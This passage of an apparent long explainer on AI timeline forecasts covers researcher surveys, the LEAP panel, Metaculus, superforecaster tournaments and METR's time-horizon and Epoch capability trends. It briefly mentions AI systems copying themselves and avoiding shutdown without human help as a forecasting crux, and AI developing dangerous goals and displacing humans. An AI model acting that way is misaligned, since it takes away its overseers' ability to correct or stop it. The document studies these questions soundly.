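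Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas had covered since they began working in them, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. An area that had covered 24% of the distance in six years, for example, would need another 19. The median result in 2023 was also 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This estimate is rough, because respondents had typically worked in their areas for only about five years, and 60% of them said that progress had been faster in the second half of that time. It also concerns single areas, and the last area to reach human level would take longer than the typical one.

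These results make the FAOL dates look too late, but they do not show that the HLMI dates are right. People who think through examples may answer more carefully than those who form a quick impression of "every task" and may overlook the tasks that are hard to automate. The HLMI answers are also inconsistent with other answers. In 2023 the pooled date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the date for HLMI, although HLMI covers every task.

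Adamczewski treats the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as different wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. On the 2023 data, this and his other changes give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled median falls in the period from 2046 to 2076, while neither of the latest separate medians does. He argues that readers will remember one number however the survey presents its results, and that they currently choose the earlier one. Of the 20 citing works he checked, seven reported an overall date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

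Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. But if respondents did have two events in mind, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Respondents also disagreed so sharply about FAOL that any average is hard to interpret. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that individuals gave for 2080 and 2100, the answers clustered near 0% and near 100%.

His more useful recommendation is to publish the spread of opinion. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, so a quarter thought it practically impossible by then and another quarter thought it more likely than not. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it gets narrower as more people answer, however much they disagree.

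AI researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Doubts about present methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey conducted for its panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Because the question covered only current approaches, this figure doesn't refute forecasts of human-level machines by the 2040s, though people sometimes quote it as if it did.

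The two survey results are compatible because the AAAI question was about a method and the AI Impacts question was about a date. Suppose a researcher gives present methods a 15% chance of reaching HLMI by 2042 and thinks that, if they fail, there is a 41% chance that better methods will reach it by then. Her total is 15% plus 41% of the remaining 85%, or about 50%. She would have been among the 76% in the AAAI survey, and her median year for HLMI is 2042.

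Eighteen years is also a long time in this field. In 2006, eighteen years before the 2024 survey, neural networks did not yet dominate AI. A researcher who expects one or two more changes of that size can give a date in the early 2040s without contradiction.

The AAAI result is evidence against the scaling maximalists' forecasts of AGI by about 2030, but weaker evidence than it looks. Companies change how they train their systems as well as scaling them up, and respondents may have disagreed about which changes still count as a "current approach".

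### Who answers

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Some of this bias is unavoidable, since people who expected little from AI are less likely to have made a career of it. Invited researchers with strong views may also be more likely to reply.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second point in detail. In 2023 the group invited about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. The response rate was 15%. An analysis of 199 surveys found an expected rate of about 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations, and another recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. Of those who answered any question in the AI Impacts survey, 95% finished it, so few people left because they disliked the questions.

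AI Impacts also looked up details of non-respondents. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, though they made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the others, so a balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date. AI safety researchers are probably more willing to take part, but no more than 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them.

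The people who ran the survey wrote this defence, and most of it concerns their questions about human extinction. They report, for instance, that the median estimate of that risk is still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject. That doesn't show whether those respondents would also give the same dates as respondents as a whole. Still, the checks on who took part apply to every question, and they make it unlikely that a small group of enthusiasts produced the result.

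The most important gap in the sample is people who build the largest systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from those companies. If those researchers share the early dates that their chief executives give, including more of them would make the median forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate. Company researchers know about systems that nobody outside has seen, but they also chose to join firms that are betting on an early date, and many of them stand to gain if outsiders believe that date.

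Skill in AI research does not amount to skill in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. AI Impacts describes the dates as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of a minister's adviser.

### The age of the newest answers

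Respondents to the most recent round answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, so the answers take no account of anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. The median forecast for HLMI had been changing quickly. It moved thirteen years earlier in the sixteen months before October 2023, and another five years earlier, to 2042, in the fourteen months after that. If it had kept moving at the slower of those rates, a survey in December 2026 would put HLMI in about 2033. That is an extrapolation from two rounds. Nobody has asked the question again, and respondents may have grown more cautious since, but 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

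In a small sign of change, Playtech reports that 22.3% of the 103 respondents to an October 2026 Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. AGI here means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to compare with the AI Impacts series, and its definition of AGI does not cover manual work, which HLMI includes.

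## Forecasting panels and how their recent forecasts fared

A survey collects one set of answers from each researcher and seldom shows which of them forecast well. Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, include questions that will be resolved within a year or two, and score the forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel includes some of the company researchers whom AI Impacts has trouble reaching.

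The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of an American intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament on world politics. Their skill on those questions may or may not carry over to forecasting technology decades ahead.

For many questions, panelists give a middle estimate, a low figure they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. In the early rounds, the median expert estimated that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, with a low figure of 9%. The public's middle estimate was 10%. Superforecasters were usually close to the experts, and a little more cautious where they differed.

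Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Forecasts varied far more between individuals than between these groups. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

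Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is professional performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if workers improve by using AI. A footnote in the institute's announcement paraphrases the standard as "top human performance", which is stricter than the full definition.

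The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures for each year by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

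LEAP's AGI forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' latest survey, since HLMI includes physical work and should come later than LEAP's AGI. The difference is more likely due to the wording of the question than to the panel's mix of professions, whose forecasts are similar. LEAP asks about every occupation, as does AI Impacts' FAOL question, which also gets late dates. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree.

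### Questions that a later vote will settle

The institute can't look up whether AGI exists the way it can look up a company's revenue. For questions like this, it asks panelists to predict what the panel will say at a later date, then scores them against the panel's later answers. These forecasts are easy to misreport, and the institute misreported some of them in November 2025.

In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal showed that the institute had confused three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid"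 will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will choose it.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress nine times in ten, and to mistake slower progress for rapid progress one time in five. She should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 90% of 23% plus 20% of 77%, or about 36%. If the institute asks her for a share of panelists instead, her best answer depends on the scoring rule. In a similar example, titotal calculated a best answer of 35% under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses, and 20% under a rule that penalises errors in proportion to their size.

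Converting the reported 23% into a probability requires knowing what each panelist thought of the others' judgement. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, and others probably misread it too. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also pointed out in a comment on titotal's post that even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, so panelists who expected less than that had no option that matched their view.

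The institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the format, arguing that nobody can score a plain opinion about a loosely described future, and that even a panelist who would always answer "rapid" can usefully predict what the others will say. It also argued that the error, in one of 18 questions, had no large effect on its main findings.

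For the 2026 AGI question, panelists forecast the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. The 80% is still a forecast of a vote, and panelists may expect the vote to come some years after the event. The institute plans to run LEAP until 2028, but the question stays open until 2100, so someone would have to reconvene the panel to settle it.

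### Metaculus and its two tests

Metaculus lists specific tests in advance. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the easier of its two main AGI questions, requires a single system to pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

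The harder question is about the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and may send images and audio. It must also answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and assemble a model car with a robot. *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats these criteria for users of the betting site Manifold.

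| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |

The 2022 figures come from Rose Hadshar, who has written about AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the rest come from Metaculus itself.

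Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved fourteen months later. The passing of time can explain the whole shift, without any growth in doubt. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. By June 2026 nothing had met the criteria, and roughly a third of the probability had been on dates that had now passed. Spreading the rest over the remaining years in the same proportions gives a median in about 2029. The actual median was June 2028, so forecasters, if anything, expected weakly general AI slightly sooner than their old forecasts implied.

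The forecasts for separate questions are also somewhat inconsistent. In October 2025, forecasters expected superintelligence about 33 months after weakly general AI, or in mid-2030, three years before they expected the first general AI system. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the general system, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other. The model car test for the general system may also contribute, since a superintelligence without a capable robot would fail it.

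### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They worked partly in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

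In one question, superforecasters and experts forecast when a single publicly known system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar reports medians of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The groups differed more about AI than about any other subject. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports median probabilities of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts for human extinction from any cause by 2100.

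Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 20.5% and experts at 45.5%. In an unpaid survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. Superforecasters may have thought Bostrom would apply a lower standard, or they may have answered less carefully when nobody was scoring them.

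The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants, all of whom were experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

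The two groups' views hardly converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

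Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, most of which would be resolved by 2030. For example, a worried participant might start with an estimate of 25% and think an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. One of the best cruxes was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

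Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they differed greatly over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

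The two groups disagreed because they started from different places. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. So two people can agree that machines will outperform humans at nearly all mental work this century and still differ by four centuries about when machines will be in charge.

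### Recent forecasts and their outcomes

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI did much better than most participants had expected. In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%. Across these four AI outcomes, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

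The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

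Later forecasts have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly newcomers to the field, who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed forecasts by several groups, including LEAP, of which Todd is a member. The table combines the results of both reviews with the institute's.

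| Forecast | Who made it | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
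| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. AI passed the level that the LEAP experts, forecasting in 2025, expected for the end of 2030 more than four years early. But the AI Digest respondents predicted the 2025 result almost exactly, so people could forecast AI's performance on the test accurately a year ahead.

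The results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, are harder to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on the Hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon matched the 2030 forecast, scoring 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three of them, though none had solved more than one on its own. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems, so comparing it with the 33% doesn't measure improvement.

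Forecasters underestimated revenue even when they expected fast progress. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest respondents had started from an outdated figure, but correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. Many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold in a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

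The panels' most dramatic miss may be in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not validated the solution, and doing so could take several years. If it holds, it came about 28 years before the median date. One early result can't prove a median wrong, because researchers who named 2054 may also have given some chance to the next few years, but hardly anyone seems to have expected it this soon. If the solution fails, one of the hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI claimed in October to have solved might still meet the survey's description.

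Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others were too slow. He also scores his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it passed that by the end of 2025. He had given a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Of the five forecasts he scores from his time on the panel, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

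Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as their country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Predictions from the heads of AI companies were also too early, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months".

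### Short-range errors and long-range dates

Part of the error on benchmarks came from poor extrapolation. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds that a system solves a typical problem double every few months. Starting from 2%, four doublings bring the score to 25%, and four more bring it to 84%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the early scores will greatly underestimate later scores, but can correct the mistake without changing any belief about AGI. Todd also says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

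The tournament results give limited support to the experts' earlier dates. On each of the four AI questions, the experts had given the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is only between two and four to one. Even that ratio measures which group understood near-term progress better, and it applies to the choice between 2046 and 2060 only if the later date rested on expecting that progress to be slow.

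Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level machines. Someone like Erdil can therefore forecast next year's scores correctly and still expect AGI to take decades. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted more progress in 2025 than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute likewise found almost no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

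Benchmarks also become easier to beat for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release and that test questions leak into training data. Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers pay for work they find useful, and the panelists' revenue forecasts were far off. But revenue can grow quickly while people still do most of the work. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025; most panelists had expected 4%.

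The errors are therefore strong evidence against late AGI forecasts that assumed machines would struggle for decades with hard mathematics or programming, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that expect the delay to come from turning such skills into reliable work across every occupation. LEAP's members have changed their long-range views only slightly. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, where electricity is an 8, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

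More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 3%. The result will favour the experts by three to one if he has, but will barely separate the groups otherwise, since both thought it almost certain that he would not.

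## Extending measured trends in AI capability

In the 2022 tournament, the typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The AI trend that people extend most often is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose task length because AI agents (models connected to tools, such as a code editor) seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step.

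### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it hires skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the AI agent six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

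The next step is to fit a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

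The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task varies. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR (2026) published those for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 in January, before it corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March.

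| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

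*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration since 2024. In the January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these numbers. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

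METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five separate hard tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

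### From hours to months and years

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length at time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the starting date *t*₀, and *d* is the doubling time. Take 16 hours in March 2026 as the start. A work-month of 167 hours is about ten times as long, which needs 3.4 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which needs 7.

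| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 (10 months) | November 2027 (20 months) |
| 4 months | May 2027 (14 months) | July 2028 (28 months) |
| 7 months | March 2028 (24 months) | April 2030 (49 months) |

Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the date when the horizon reaches a work-year by 21 months. The fastest and slowest rates in the table give dates less than two and a half years apart. Errors in the starting point matter even less. If the true horizon in March was half the estimate, each date would be one doubling time later.

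The median forecasts in AI Impacts' survey were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation of labour. Disagreement about the doubling time could not produce a gap that large, so much of the disagreement must be about whether the trend will last and what a long horizon on METR's tasks implies for real work.

Forecasts from the LEAP panel suggest that many experts expected the trend to slow sharply. In spring 2026, when the record 80% horizon was an hour and a half, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or 17 months in total at the slower historical rate. A date of 2030 implies that each doubling takes at least a year and a half. The experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the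 survey closed in May. Some panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but others may not have calculated when the trend would reach eight hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch can compare systems that took different tests. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Since speeding up in 2024, progress on this measure has stayed fairly steady through 2026.

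The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The rule comes from the models METR tested, so this does not independently confirm METR's trend. But the index kept rising after METR's tasks became too easy, which is some evidence that the trend did not stop in the spring.

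Both series may also share a bias toward programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on these fields, where a computer can check answers. AI companies can train models by rewarding correct answers there, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Anthropic's models seem to have started improving faster again. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with one jump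 at Mythos.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed. One company can progress faster while the best public models improve at a steady rate, but if the faster rate spread to the whole field, even the four-month dates would be too late.

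### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that reliability is the main weakness of current AI, and that a 50% success rate doesn't measure it. Requiring a higher success rate gives much shorter horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's older set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

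METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. Mythos's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, a gap of 2.4 doublings, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each milestone by 9 to 17 months. Extending the curve through these two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That is nearly eight doublings short of the 50% horizon of 16 hours, so requiring 99% success would mean a delay of roughly two and a half to four and a half years.

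The 99% figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. How much reliability matters also depends on how easily the work can be checked. A programmer who can test code in seconds can let an agent try several times, whereas an agent that sends payments to suppliers may get only one chance.

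### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no other people or agents, and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. It also says its task times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project.

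METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) partly addresses the objection that the measure covers only software. It applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but from very different levels, and much of the data was less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

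Models have done less well at work that requires judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000. The best result was a gain of about 1.5%, while people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1%.

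The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that its agents completed without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to these four percentages, using three and six hours to represent the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and about 2.4 hours in October. The horizon on real research tasks was far shorter than on METR's tasks, but it doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. Starting from 2.4 hours in October, the horizon would reach a work-year in early 2030 if it doubled every four months, and in mid-2032 if it doubled every seven. These dates are roughly two years later than those from METR's tasks. The fit is crude, and part of the improvement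 may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents.

Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion by looking at the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. He puts this horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap may depend on whose working time is used, since an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave the ECI-based estimates three to four times as long as Naam's.

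He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, agents are completing more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, and METR's expectation that all success rates will improve together does not hold for real work. Someone who needs dependable agents would then have good reason to expect to wait much longer than the 50% trend implies.

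### Few long tasks, and some cheating

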